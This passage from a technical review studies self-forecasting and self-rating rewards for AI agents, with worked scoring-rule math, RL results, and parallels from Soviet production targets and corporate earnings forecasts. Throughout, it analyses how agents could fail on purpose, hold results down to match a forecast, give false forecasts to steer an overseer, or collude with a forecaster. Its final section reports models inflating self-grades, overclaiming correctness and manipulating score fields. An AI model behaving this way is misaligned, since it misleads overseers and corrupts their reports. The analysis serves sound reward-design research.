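Some researchers have trained agents on their own ratings anyway, though these agents rate their progress at each step rather than forecast a score. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Self-Guide, in which the agent labels its progress positive, neutral or negative before each action and gives a short reason. The label stays in the agent's context to guide that action. During training, a positive label can also add 0.1 points to the agent's reward, while a neutral label adds nothing and a negative label can subtract 0.1.

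When the labels have full weight, an agent that labeled all 50 steps of a long household task positive would earn 5 points from them, compared with 1 point for completing the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this reward doesn't take the form Ng and colleagues' theorem requires. They give the labels no weight for the first 40 of 100 training steps, raise them to full weight over the next ten, and remove the weight between training steps 70 and 80.

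The table shows success rates for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on online shopping tasks.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward, no labels | 32.0% |
| Agent writes labels but earns nothing for them | 49.2% |
| Labels earn reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Labels earn reward later and keep earning it | 53.2% |
| Labels earn reward later, then stop | 56.3% |

Rewarding the labels from the start did worse than not rewarding them at all. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable early labels, though the incentive to give positive labels could also have contributed. The largest gain came from writing the labels, which also raised success rates for the other two models and on the other two benchmarks. This is better evidence that self-assessment during a task can help than the earlier experiments with untrained agents. However, the agents trained with the labels in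 place and wrote more text at every step, so the result doesn't separate the effect of self-assessment from that of extra reasoning.

*Evaluate-as-Action*, from March 2026, uses ratings more cautiously. Shu, Zhang and colleagues trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After every search, the agent had to write a short assessment of the results and rate them from 0 to 10. The system replied with one of three fixed messages. It told the agent to ignore the results and reword the search if the rating was 3 or lower, suggested a more targeted search if the rating was middling, and told the agent to rely on the results if the rating was above 7. The reply depended only on the number, with no check on whether the rating was right.

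The agent made five attempts at each training question. Its reward measured how closely its answer matched the reference answer, with nothing for an attempt that skipped a rating. An attempt with an above-average reward had a positive training signal, and one with a below-average reward had a negative one. The ratings then changed the strength of that signal for each search, multiplying it by

1 + λ*z̃*,

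where *z̃* is the number of standard deviations by which the rating is above or below the average for that attempt, and λ rises from 0.1 for a rating of 0 to 0.5 for a rating of 10. A minimum just above zero stops the multiplier from reversing the signal.

In one example, the agent had to find which of two films had earned $36.8 million in the United States. It rated its first search 5, because the results covered only the other film, and its second search 10, because they contained the exact figure. The ratings have an average of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so *z̃* is −1 for the first search and 1 for the second. The multipliers are 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the answer is right, training reinforces the second search about twice as strongly as the first.

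The final answer decides whether the signal is positive or negative, so a high rating doesn't earn any reward by itself. If an attempt fails, its highest-rated search gets the largest penalty, which should discourage false confidence. Giving every search a 10 has no effect, because *z̃* is then zero for every search.

These safeguards don't check whether the agent rated the right searches highly. If it rates a useless search 10 and a useful one 5 but still answers correctly, training reinforces the useless search more. Shu and colleagues don't report how accurate the ratings were.

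Across seven sets of questions, the trained agent with 3 billion parameters answered 44.0 percent correctly, and the one with 7 billion answered 47.1 percent. AutoRefine, the strongest competing method, reached 40.5 and 45.5 percent. The advantage came from questions that required combining several facts. On Natural Questions, which has simpler factual questions, the smaller agent scored 38.5 percent, below AutoRefine's 46.7 percent.

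Shu and colleagues then removed parts of the method and tested the smaller agent on the four harder sets:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.0% |
| Ratings and messages, but no change to the training signal | 39.8% |
| No ratings or messages | 33.5% |

The ratings and messages accounted for 6.3 points of the improvement, and the rescaling for only 1.2. Even that small gain is uncertain, because a separate comparison of rescaling strengths gives 40.1 percent for the same settings as the full method. The experiment also doesn't show whether the ratings had to be accurate, or whether the agent benefited simply from pausing to assess each search and receiving advice. Sending the same messages after random ratings would help separate these explanations.

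### Using a separate estimator

If a separate model makes the forecasts, the agent can't lowball the first one. That model can forecast the score before the agent does anything, and the true score can replace the last forecast. The total reward is then the true score minus the first forecast, which the agent didn't choose.

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, first tested how well an ordinary estimator of future reward ranks actions. They paused runs, sampled several possible next actions and continued from each one several times to see which did best. The estimator ranked the actions better than chance near the end of a run, but did little better than guessing when the end was far off.

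SCALE adds a separate estimator of the chance of success, trained on whether past runs succeeded. SCALE credits each action with the immediate change in the estimated chance, plus later changes at decreasing weight. It compares the estimator's Brier score with the score from always forecasting the overall success rate. If the estimator does no better, SCALE gives its credit zero weight.

On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SCALE averaged 49.1 percent success. It reached 44.0 percent without the success-based credit and 31.1 percent when each action got credit only for the immediate change. The simple subtraction in the four-step example can therefore do more harm than good, even when the agent doesn't write the estimates.

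SCALE keeps training its estimator alongside the agent. A frozen estimator would be harder for the agent to influence, but it could become inaccurate as the agent's behavior changes. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on prerecorded runs to imitate a larger model's step labels. Training with those labels as a reward was unstable, which they attribute to differences between the recorded runs and the new ones. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* instead uses a general-purpose model with no training on the task, so it doesn't depend on one set of recorded runs. Any estimator that reads the agent's log may still respond to the agent's confident comments as well as to its work.

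Training can also use the agent's internal probabilities instead of asking it for a number. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions. They rewarded each question that raised the probability the model assigned to the secret word, and did not penalize questions that lowered it. A 4-billion-parameter model found the word in 33.7 percent of games, compared with 24.4 percent after training on outcomes alone. Training collapsed when the extra reward had too much weight. The method also requires a known answer, and a program rebuilt from its documentation has no single correct version.

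### Rewarding only accurate forecasts

Rewarding forecasts only for accuracy, as in the training methods described earlier, gives the agent no reason to show steady progress. Adding an accuracy penalty to a reward for progress is less effective. Suppose success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and the agent earns the outcome minus its first forecast *f*, with a squared-error penalty of weight *k*. If its true chance of success is *p*, its expected reward is

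*p* − *f* − *k*[(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)].

The agent's expected reward is highest when its forecast *f* equals *p* − 1/(2*k*), where *p* is its chance of success. With *k* = 1, an agent with a 70 percent chance of success does best to forecast 20 percent. Even with *k* = 10, it would forecast 65 percent. A safer design would reward the forecasts only for accuracy and base credit for the work on something else.

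The accuracy reward must also be a proper scoring rule, one that gives the highest expected reward for an honest forecast. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trained a fact-checking model with a bonus of 0.15 times its stated confidence when it was right and a penalty of 0.10 times its confidence when it was wrong. If *p* is the model's probability of being right, the expected bonus is its stated confidence multiplied by 0.25*p* − 0.10. A model that is more than 40 percent likely to be right therefore maximizes its expected bonus by stating 100 percent confidence.

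### Checking the steps directly

Evidence from other attempts can expose some false claims about which steps mattered. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) had search agents cite the earlier turns that contained important evidence, and gave the cited turns of successful runs extra credit during training. An agent could exploit this by citing every turn, so the system compares attempts at the same question. It removes the extra credit if a failed attempt also cited a similar turn, and increases it if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones did. This check works only when several attempts contain similar steps. On a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, *Self-Credit* beat the strongest competing training methods by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one.

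Direct checks can reward the wrong things too. *SEVA* scores the format, evidence, reasoning, verdict and error diagnosis separately, because rewarding only the verdict had produced no improvement. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 64.9 to 69.0. But good reasoning with a wrong verdict gets about 0.63 points, more than the roughly 0.28 for a correct verdict with poor reasoning. If the checks give flawed but plausible reasoning a high score, a wrong answer can therefore get more points than a right one.

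For the agent rebuilding a program, the evaluator could run the unfinished version on a private set of inputs after each step and compare its output with the original program's. If the match rises from 40 to 55 percent, the step earns 15 points, whatever the agent forecast. Breaking the program and repairing it earns nothing overall, because the rise cancels the fall. This reward measures only the program's current state, so it undervalues groundwork that helps later, such as reorganizing the code before adding a feature. Counting later changes towards earlier steps, as SCALE does, would partly correct this.

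## When the forecaster can steer the result

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster can't affect the outcome, but an agent produces the outcome it predicts. When the only results are pass and fail, some rewards make it worthwhile for the agent to fail on purpose, as the training experiments showed. When the result is a mark on a scale, the agent has the less obvious option of working normally until it makes its forecast and then stopping there, without improving its work further.

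### Holding a score down to match a forecast

Let scores run from 0 to 1, so that 0.6 means the finished program passes 60 percent of the hidden tests. Suppose the agent forecasts *f*, finishes with a score of *x* and earns a reward of

*x* − *k*(*x* − *f*)²,

where *k* is the weight given to accuracy. After the forecast, improving the program raises the reward only until *x* reaches *f* + 1/(2*k*). Beyond that point, the growing forecast error costs more than the higher score earns.

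For example, the agent might honestly forecast 0.6 halfway through a run, then discover a simple fix that would bring the program to 0.8.

| *k* | Score at which the agent does best to stop | Reward for stopping there | Reward for reaching 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.605 | −1.20 |

With *k* = 10, the agent does best by leaving out most of the fix. If it had known about the fix earlier, it would have forecast 0.8 and earned 0.8, so the harm comes when work goes better than expected. The agent would look like an excellent forecaster in the records, because its score would never exceed its forecast by more than 0.05. Holding back is ruled out for every possible forecast only if *k* is at most 0.5.

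The same penalty discourages useful risks. Suppose the agent can choose between a safe approach that is certain to score 0.6 and a new design that is equally likely to score 0.5 or 0.9. The new design averages 0.7, but its score will always differ from an honest forecast of 0.7 by 0.2. The expected reward is therefore 0.7 − 0.04*k*, which is less than 0.6 once *k* exceeds 2.5. The agent then earns more reward on average with the safe approach, even though that approach produces a worse program on average.

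### A reward that always favors a better score

Both faults disappear if the reward is

2*xf* − *f*².

For any forecast above zero, this rises with *x*, so the agent always gains by improving the program. In the example with a forecast of 0.6, it earns 0.42 for stopping at 0.65 and 0.60 for reaching 0.8. If its average score is *m*, its expected reward is

2*mf* − *f*² = *m*² − (*f* − *m*)².

The best forecast is therefore the average score the agent actually expects, however widely the possible scores spread around it. The new design earns 0.7² = 0.49 on average, and the safe approach earns 0.6² = 0.36.

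The formula also equals *x*² − (*x* − *f*)². When the score is pass or fail, *x* is 1 or 0, so *x*² equals *x* and the formula becomes the RLCR reward that Damani and colleagues used. Their method therefore extends to percentage scores, but the reward for the work has to be the square of the score instead of the score.

Under this rule, an extra point of score is worth 2*f, where f is the agent's forecast, so an agent that has forecast 0.1 gains little from doing better. If the developer also penalizes the agent for using tokens, a low forecast could leave it with no reason to keep working.

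The formula can also encourage gambles whose results the agent learns before it makes its forecast, because it can then forecast the score correctly and earn *x*². A guaranteed score of 0.7 earns 0.49, but an even chance of 0 or 1 earns 0.5 on average. Adding a large reward for the score itself reduces both problems without affecting the incentive to forecast honestly. With 5*x* added, the agent would take that gamble only if the guaranteed score were below about 0.54, close to the correct cutoff of 0.5.

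### A worker, a manager and a deadline

Employers have the same problem when they ask people how long their work will take. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, modeled a software worker and a manager who both receive scores based on a forecast and the actual completion time:

1. The worker tells the manager what they know about the task.
2. The manager combines this with other information and predicts how long the task will take if the worker makes a full effort.
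3. The worker does the task, either as fast as possible or more slowly.

The goal is for the worker to share information honestly and make a full effort, for the manager to report the true average, and for the two to gain nothing by colluding. Bacon and colleagues proved that a pair of scoring rules achieves all of this if and only if it meets four conditions:

- The worker's expected score is highest when the prediction equals the average completion time, given everything the two know.
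- The same is true of the manager's expected score.
- The worker's score never rises when the task takes longer, whatever the prediction.
- The sum of the two scores never rises when the task takes longer.

Rules that look sensible can give the worker a reason to hide information. Suppose the worker's score is twice the predicted time minus the actual time, and the manager loses the squared error of the prediction. This always rewards the worker for finishing sooner and the manager for predicting accurately. But the worker also gains from a longer prediction, and so has a reason to hide any information that the task is easy.

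The pair can do even better by colluding. If both know that the task takes 10 hours at full effort, they could agree that the manager will predict 15 hours and the worker will take exactly 15. The table compares this with a rule from the paper's simulations, which meets the four conditions if both people receive it. It assumes that no task may take more than 20 hours.

| | Predict 10 hours, take 10 | Predict 15 hours, take 15 |
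|---|---|---|
| Worker's score, flawed rule | 10 | 15 |
| Manager's loss, flawed rule | 0 | 0 |
| Each person's score, sound rule | 100 | 25 |

The sound rule is again 2*xf* − *f*², apart from a constant, where *x* is the number of hours saved compared with the 20-hour limit and *f* is the manager's prediction of *x*.

The proof holds only if the worker doesn't mind working at full effort or has other reasons to do so. Under that assumption, the scores must avoid rewarding slowness, but they don't have to make up for the effort of working faster.

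Bacon and colleagues developed the theory because of a system IBM had used since 2009. Managers recorded a prediction for each task on a "Blue Sheet", and the top scorers received recognition. The system met none of the four goals. Its data contained some evidence of collusion, though much of the information was self-reported.

For AI agents, the worker could be the agent doing the task, and the manager could be a separate model that reads the agent's log and forecasts its score. A developer who trained both to make the forecasts match the results could get the same collusion. The working agent might write a modest plan in its log, the forecaster might predict a modest score, and the agent might then do just well enough to earn that score.

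Repeated forecasts during a task are harder to reward, and Bacon and colleagues left the problem unsolved. They considered three simple methods:

- If the score is the average over all forecasts, the pair can submit many forecasts just before the task ends, when they are almost certain of the answer.
- If forecasts are due at fixed intervals, the worker may slow down to fit in another one.
- If each forecast counts for as long as it stands, the worker may spend longer on the parts that are easiest to predict.

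An agent rewarded for each hourly forecast could also benefit from making the run last longer. Rewarding the same number of forecasts in every run would remove that incentive.

Dividing the task into parts doesn't avoid the difficulty. If scores can't be negative, the worker gains by forecasting two parts separately, even when finishing one reveals nothing about the other. Bacon and colleagues showed that lowering the score for each part can correct this, so that the worker gains from separate forecasts only when finishing the first part reveals enough about the second.

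### When someone acts on the forecast

The agent may be able to make a forecast come true without changing its own work. Suppose an overseer stops every run with a forecast below 50 percent and records it as a failure. If an agent with a 70 percent chance of passing forecasts 0, the overseer stops the run without learning that it would probably have passed, and the forecast proves correct. That forecast gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while an honest forecast of 70 percent would average 0.21.

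A forecast that is accurate after people react to it is called a fixed point. There may be one, several or none, as this table shows for two reactions.

| What happens after a forecast below 50% | Chance of passing otherwise | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer stops the run | 70% | 0% and 70% |
| The overseer stops the run | 40% | 0% only |
| A person helps, making the chance 80% | 70% | 70% only |
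| A person helps, making the chance 80% | 40% | None |

In the last row, an agent that forecasts 40 percent gets help, which makes its forecast too low. If it forecasts 80 percent, it gets no help and the forecast turns out too high, so even an honest agent would look badly calibrated.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied what forecasters gain from such influence. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Three forecasts are fixed points, meaning they are accurate once readers have reacted to them: 10, 60 and 90 percent. Forecasts of 10 and 90 percent both get an expected Brier score of 0.09, which is better than the 0.24 for 60 percent because lower scores are better. The score therefore gives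 the AI no reason to choose 10 percent over 90 percent, even though the lower forecast makes a run less likely.

The forecast with the best expected score is often not even accurate. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, worked out a simple case in which the probability of an event moves some of the way towards the forecast. If the probability was originally *p* and moves by a fraction *α* of the distance, then for *α* below one half, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is

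*p* + *α*(2*p* − 1)/(2 − 4*α*),

or 0 or 1 if the formula goes past them. Forecasts above 50 percent become too high, and forecasts below 50 percent become too low, because a more extreme outcome is easier to predict.

An agent's forecast could have this kind of influence if an overseer gave more computing time to runs that looked promising. Suppose a run has a 70 percent chance of passing and *α* is 0.2. The agent gets its best expected score by forecasting about 77 percent, which raises the true chance to about 71 percent. Its expected Brier score improves only from 0.210 to 0.207, so an agent might not learn to do this in practice, but the incentive always favors a forecast other than the honest one.

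Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in every situation. Under fairly general assumptions, an accurate forecast with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never the one with the highest expected score. They also bounded the error. In the pass/fail example, the Brier score can make it worthwhile to misstate the final probability by at most *α* times the forecast's distance from 50 percent. With *α* = 0.2, this is at most 10 percentage points.

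When there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, the designer can make the error as small as they like by using a different scoring rule. But that rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They proved that every rule with a small enough error has this defect.

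With more than two outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is weak, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. This limit would apply to an agent giving separate probabilities for a low, medium or high score. In simulations with five outcomes and the equivalent of the Brier score, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. The simulated situations were randomly generated, so this figure is weak evidence of how large the error would be for real agents.

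One remedy, described by Oesterheld and colleagues, is to train the forecaster to match its forecast to the outcomes while treating those outcomes as given, so that it gets no credit for making them easier to predict. Under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to a fixed point. A developer could approximate this method by training a separate forecaster on the results of earlier runs. However, the fixed point it reaches can depend on where training started. If early forecasts were too low and the overseer stopped the runs, the forecaster could still learn to predict 0.

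Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and fining it if an audit finds a misreport. If the expected fine is smallest for an honest forecast, the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. Adding the same audit to an ordinary scoring rule reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Chan adds that it's unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm, and that the audit assumes some knowledge of the true probability. The second problem is easier to address with agents than with human experts, because a developer can save the state of a run, continue it many times without acting on the forecast, and compare the forecast with the share of copies that pass.

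### Asking about each possible response

The problems in the table of fixed points arise because the agent is asked for one number when the answer depends on what the overseer does. The agent can instead give a conditional forecast, which states its chance of passing if it continues alone and if a person helps. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that a correct forecast then exists, provided the forecast affects the result only through the overseer's action. In the row that had no accurate forecast, the correct answer would be 40 percent alone and 80 percent with help.

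If the forecast stays in the agent's context, it could directly affect the agent's later work. Asking a separate model for the forecast, or removing the forecast from the agent's context, would help prevent this.

Even when a correct answer exists, the agent may not have a reason to give it. Boeken and colleagues give an example with two actions, which could be continuing a run or restarting it. Suppose the run has a 50 percent chance of passing if it continues and 25 percent if it restarts, and the overseer picks the action with the higher forecast. If the agent forecasts honestly, the run continues and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the agent instead forecasts only 20 percent for continuing, the overseer restarts the run, and the agent's honest forecast for restarting gets a lower, better expected score of about 0.19. Nobody tests the false forecast, because the overseer never lets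 the run continue.

They proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, but found two ways to avoid the problem. If the overseer always takes the action that looks best, the agent can receive a reward for how well that action turns out, plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be less than the difference in value between the best action and the next best. In the example, continuing raises the chance of passing by 25 percentage points. If a pass earns 1 point and the accuracy bonus is at most 0.2 points, the agent earns more by forecasting honestly than by steering the overseer towards a restart.

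The other method requires several outcomes for the same forecast. It subtracts the part of the Brier score that comes from chance, so that an uncertain run costs the agent no more than a predictable one. For *n* continuations, of which a share *s* pass, the penalty is

(*s* − *f*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

If the agent forecasts 50 percent and seven of ten copies pass, the penalty is 0.04 − 0.21/9, or about 0.017. Averaged over many sets of copies, the penalty equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance. An honest forecast therefore has an expected penalty of zero whether the chance is 5, 50 or 95 percent. The agent no longer gains anything by failing on purpose, and even a small reward for passing makes trying worthwhile.

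This requires at least two continuations for every forecast, and many more for a precise estimate. It also doesn't stop an agent from adjusting its result to match an earlier forecast, since it still penalizes results that are better than the agent predicted.

Boeken and colleagues also discuss an earlier method in which the overseer must sometimes choose an action at random. The method gives more weight to the score when the action was unlikely. An action taken only one time in ten has its score counted ten times as much, so the agent can't safely lie about it. The drawback is that the overseer must sometimes stop a promising run or continue a poor one.

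### When the forecaster wants a particular decision

Agents may also care about the decision for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of their forecasts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in a park and hiring a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

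The Brier score penalizes a small exaggeration only slightly. If an agent believes it has a 40 percent chance of passing and the overseer stops runs with forecasts below 50 percent, then forecasting 50 percent adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to its expected penalty. An agent that has learned to finish tasks may value continuing far more than avoiding that penalty.

Boutilier proposes compensating the forecaster for what it loses from the decision. If continuing is worth 0.3 to the agent, the developer adds 0.3 to its reward whenever its forecast stops the run. The agent then has no stake in the decision, and an ordinary proper scoring rule works again. To score the forecast, the overseer still has to find out what would have happened if the run had continued. The mayor can observe the weather wherever the ceremony is held, but a stopped run has no final score unless a copy continues.

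The developer also has to know how much the agent values each decision. Boutilier shows that a developer with only a rough estimate can still limit how much the agent gains by misreporting, and can reduce the damage by making accuracy count for more near the threshold. An estimate that is much too high would create the opposite incentive. If continuing is worth nothing to the agent, giving it 0.3 for a stopped run encourages it to forecast failure.

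### Soviet production targets

Soviet planners tried to solve a similar problem in factories. A factory normally earned a bonus for meeting a target, so its manager had a reason to understate how much it could produce. A 1971 reform let the factory choose its own target and paid more for an ambitious one.

Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analyzed the scheme in 1976. The planners began with a tentative target *t*₀ and a tentative bonus *B*. If the factory chose a target *t* and then produced *y*, its bonus was

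*B* + *β*(*t* − *t*₀) + *α*(*y* − *t*) if it met the target, or

*B* + *β*(*t* − *t*₀) − *γ*(*t* − *y*) if it fell short.

The three rates had to satisfy 0 < *α* < *β* < *γ*, so that promised output was worth more than unexpected output, and a shortfall cost more than the promise had earned. Soviet guidelines required *α* to be at least 30 percent below *β*, and *γ* at least 30 percent above it.

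Suppose the rates are 0.7, 1 and 1.3, the tentative target is 100 with a bonus of 50, and the manager knows that the factory can produce 120.

| Target the factory chooses | Planned bonus | Actual bonus after producing 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 64 |
| 120 | 70 | 70 |
| 140 | 90 | 64 |

The honest target pays best. If output is uncertain, the factory should raise its target until the gain from promising one more unit equals the expected cost. That happens when the chance of meeting the target is

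(*γ* − *β*)/(*γ* − *α*).

With the rates above, the chance is 0.3/0.6, or 50 percent, so the factory's best target is its median output. Raising *γ* to 1.7 increases the chance to 70 percent and makes the best target more cautious.

The scheme therefore elicits a point in the range of possible results, and Weitzman shows that planners can choose which point. The rule 2*xf* − *f*² elicits the average, which can be very different. If a program has a 60 percent chance of scoring 0.9 and a 40 percent chance of scoring 0.1, its median score is 0.9 but its average is 0.58. An overseer who wants a score that the agent will probably reach should ask for a low point in the range.

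Higher output always raised the bonus under this scheme, so a factory had no reason to hide or waste what it could produce without extra effort. But if one more unit takes effort that the manager values at 1, making up a shortfall is worthwhile because it saves 1.3, while exceeding the target isn't because it earns only 0.7. Output would then tend to stop at the target. Weitzman considers this useful for planners because other factories can rely on the promised amount, but it would be a loss for an agent whose purpose is to write the best program it can.

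The scheme also worked less well over several years. Planners tended to base new targets on recent output, a practice economists call the ratchet. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, by Bain, Miller and colleagues, describes the conventional wisdom that managers respond by producing less than they could. In the example, a factory that reveals it can produce 120 earns 20 more than if it planned and produced 100. If the planners then make 120 the new starting point for the same bonus of 50, the gain disappears, but the factory must still produce the extra 20 units every year.

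The reform reduced this problem by fixing the tentative targets and rates for five years, though Weitzman notes that factories still had to think about the next plan. An agent that starts every run with no memory has no future targets to protect, but one that keeps notes between runs might, if a good score on one program raised the score it needed on the next.

Budgets create the same incentive to ask for too much. Weitzman gives the example of a company that builds a nuclear reactor for the government, pays part of any cost overrun and keeps a smaller part of any saving. Suppose the true cost is 100, and the company pays 50 percent of an overrun and keeps 20 percent of a saving. A budget of 120 earns it 4, while a budget of 80 costs it 10. An agent rewarded for finishing under its own token budget would have a similar reason to overestimate, though the untrained models that Lin and colleagues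 tested usually underestimated what they needed.

Rewarding the result and ignoring the target would avoid all this. Weitzman accepts that this might work when nobody needs to plan around the forecast, but a factory that uses another's output has to know how much to expect. Likewise, if nobody relies on an agent's forecast when making decisions, the reward can leave it out.

Weitzman's analysis is mainly theoretical. He had only scattered reports of how the reform worked, including reports that some factories had trouble understanding it and some planners were unsure how strictly to apply it.

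### Companies that forecast their own earnings

Company earnings forecasts offer more data on whether people adjust results to match their predictions. Managers make the forecasts, run the business and have some discretion over the accounts. For example, they can change their estimate of how many customers will fail to pay, which changes reported profit without changing the cash received. Researchers estimate the normal level of such adjustments for each kind of company and treat any difference from that level, called abnormal accruals, as a sign that managers may have manipulated earnings.

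Kasznik (1999) tested whether managers who issue annual forecasts move earnings towards them because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation for accuracy. He expected them to raise reported earnings that would otherwise fall short of the forecast and lower those that would otherwise exceed it. The second case resembles an agent that stops at 0.65. *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management* (Call, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports that he found companies whose earnings fell below their own forecasts had used accounting adjustments that increased income.

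Managers also have a financial reason to meet their forecasts. *The Rewards for Meeting or Beating Managers' Own Earnings Guidance* reports that companies whose managers do so get higher stock returns, separately from any reward for meeting outside analysts' forecasts. Managers may change the business as well as the accounts, for example by cutting useful investment to reach this quarter's figure. *Quarterly earnings guidance and real earnings management* (2022) cites a survey in which managers said they take real actions to meet their own forecasts.

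Some manipulation makes results look worse. In a survey described in Strategic Finance's *the trouble with earnings management*, chief financial officers estimated that about a third of the companies that misrepresent their earnings understate them. That figure covers misreporting for any reason, including bonuses, so it doesn't measure how often managers hold results down to match a forecast.

Forecasting doesn't necessarily increase manipulation overall. Call and colleagues compared American companies that issued quarterly forecasts between 2001 and 2010 with similar companies that didn't. The forecasting companies had 4.3 percent smaller abnormal accruals and 6.1 percent smaller abnormal revenues. Among companies that issued forecasts in four consecutive quarters, the differences were 10.9 and 14.5 percent. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for each company's earlier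 accounting behavior.

Call and colleagues suggest that managers who tell investors what to expect have less need to adjust the results later, and that a public forecast makes manipulation easier to notice. However, the companies chose whether to issue forecasts, and matching them on size, growth and predictability can't rule out other differences. Honest managers may be more willing to forecast. The main measures also leave out changes to the business itself. Call and colleagues cite another study in which frequent forecasters spent less on research and development than occasional forecasters.

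These findings are compatible with Kasznik's. He studied companies that were about to miss an annual forecast, while Call and colleagues averaged over all companies that made quarterly forecasts. Call and colleagues also checked companies that issued only annual forecasts and found adjustments no different in size from those of similar companies without forecasts. But averaging could easily hide the effect of pressure on the few companies that are about to miss.

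The age of the forecast may matter too. The quarterly forecasts were at most about 90 days old when the quarter ended, but an annual forecast can become badly outdated before the year ends. An agent that must stand by a forecast from the first hour of a week-long run is closer to the annual case. Letting it revise the forecast as it learns more would reduce the pressure to make the work fit the old number, as long as it isn't rewarded for making extra forecasts.

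## How language models game self-assessment and graders

Language models inflate the grades they give themselves when those grades determine their reward. It is much less clear whether they would distort a forecast that doesn't affect their reward. Asking an agent to forecast its final score might also draw its attention to the grader, which is a concern because some models change their behavior according to what they believe a grader will score highly.

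### When a model's own grade is its reward

Africa and Ting (2026) tested the simplest case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of earning it. The name comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their brains' pleasure centers through electrodes.

Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. They used three versions of the training, with 500 rounds in each run. The table shows how much the models' average grade for their own work exceeded their actual accuracy, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.

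| Version | Model grades itself | What determines the reward | Inflation, summaries | Inflation, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | no | outside evaluation | | |
| Honest | yes | outside evaluation | about 0.55 | about zero or negative |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade | about 0.92 | about 0.20 |

Inflation is provably the best strategy in the Selfgrade version. Suppose an honest grade earns at most *r*, which is less than 1, while a perfect grade always earns 1. The model can give itself perfect grades in every later round whatever it does now, so if it grades honestly in this round, it earns at least 1 − *r* less overall. For a summary that deserves 0.2, it earns 0.8 less.

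Llama learned to inflate its grades. On summaries, its reward in the Selfgrade version rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control version. Mistral also inflated its grades, but it still got 75 percent of the arithmetic problems right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as two sources of reward. But right answers earned no reward in the Selfgrade version, so Mistral may have kept an ability it had before training.

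Separating the grade from the reward reduced the inflation but left a large gap between the models' grades and the outside scores on summaries. Part of that gap may exist because the outside evaluation measured how closely a summary's wording matched a reference summary. A good summary in different words could score 0.2, so a model that gave it 0.7 for quality would look badly overconfident. On arithmetic and film reviews, where an answer is either right or wrong, the models' grades in the Honest version were roughly accurate or too low.

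The Control and Honest versions differ in whether the model grades itself, so comparing them roughly tests the effect of asking for a grade. Reward and accuracy moved together in both versions. But the models wrote each grade after the answer, as in the earlier experiments on asking for confidence, so asking for a grade could affect only later answers, through training.

These results are a strong warning against rewarding an agent for high forecasts, but weaker evidence about forecasts that a developer only logs or rewards for accuracy. The models were small and graded finished answers, and in the Selfgrade version they received no true scores that could contradict inflated grades. Africa and Ting also warn that more capable models might inflate grades without any reward for it, to gain people's trust or influence decisions about their deployment, though their experiment didn't test this.

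Using a second model as the grader may not prevent inflated grades if both models are still learning. In a post about the experiment, one of the two researchers predicts that models trained to grade each other would also inflate their grades, though this might only show up on harder tasks.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes similar behavior in four controlled environments. Models learned to overclaim correctness and to manipulate an exposed score field. In some cases, ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while these shortcuts became more common, so a developer who tracked only final scores could miss the increase in overclaiming. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

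### What reward-seeking means

An agent can also respond to its grader in ways unrelated to the grade it gives itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be the system that scores the model in training, an evaluation, or a monitor that checks the model's work after release, so an overseer who reads an agent's forecasts could also count as one.

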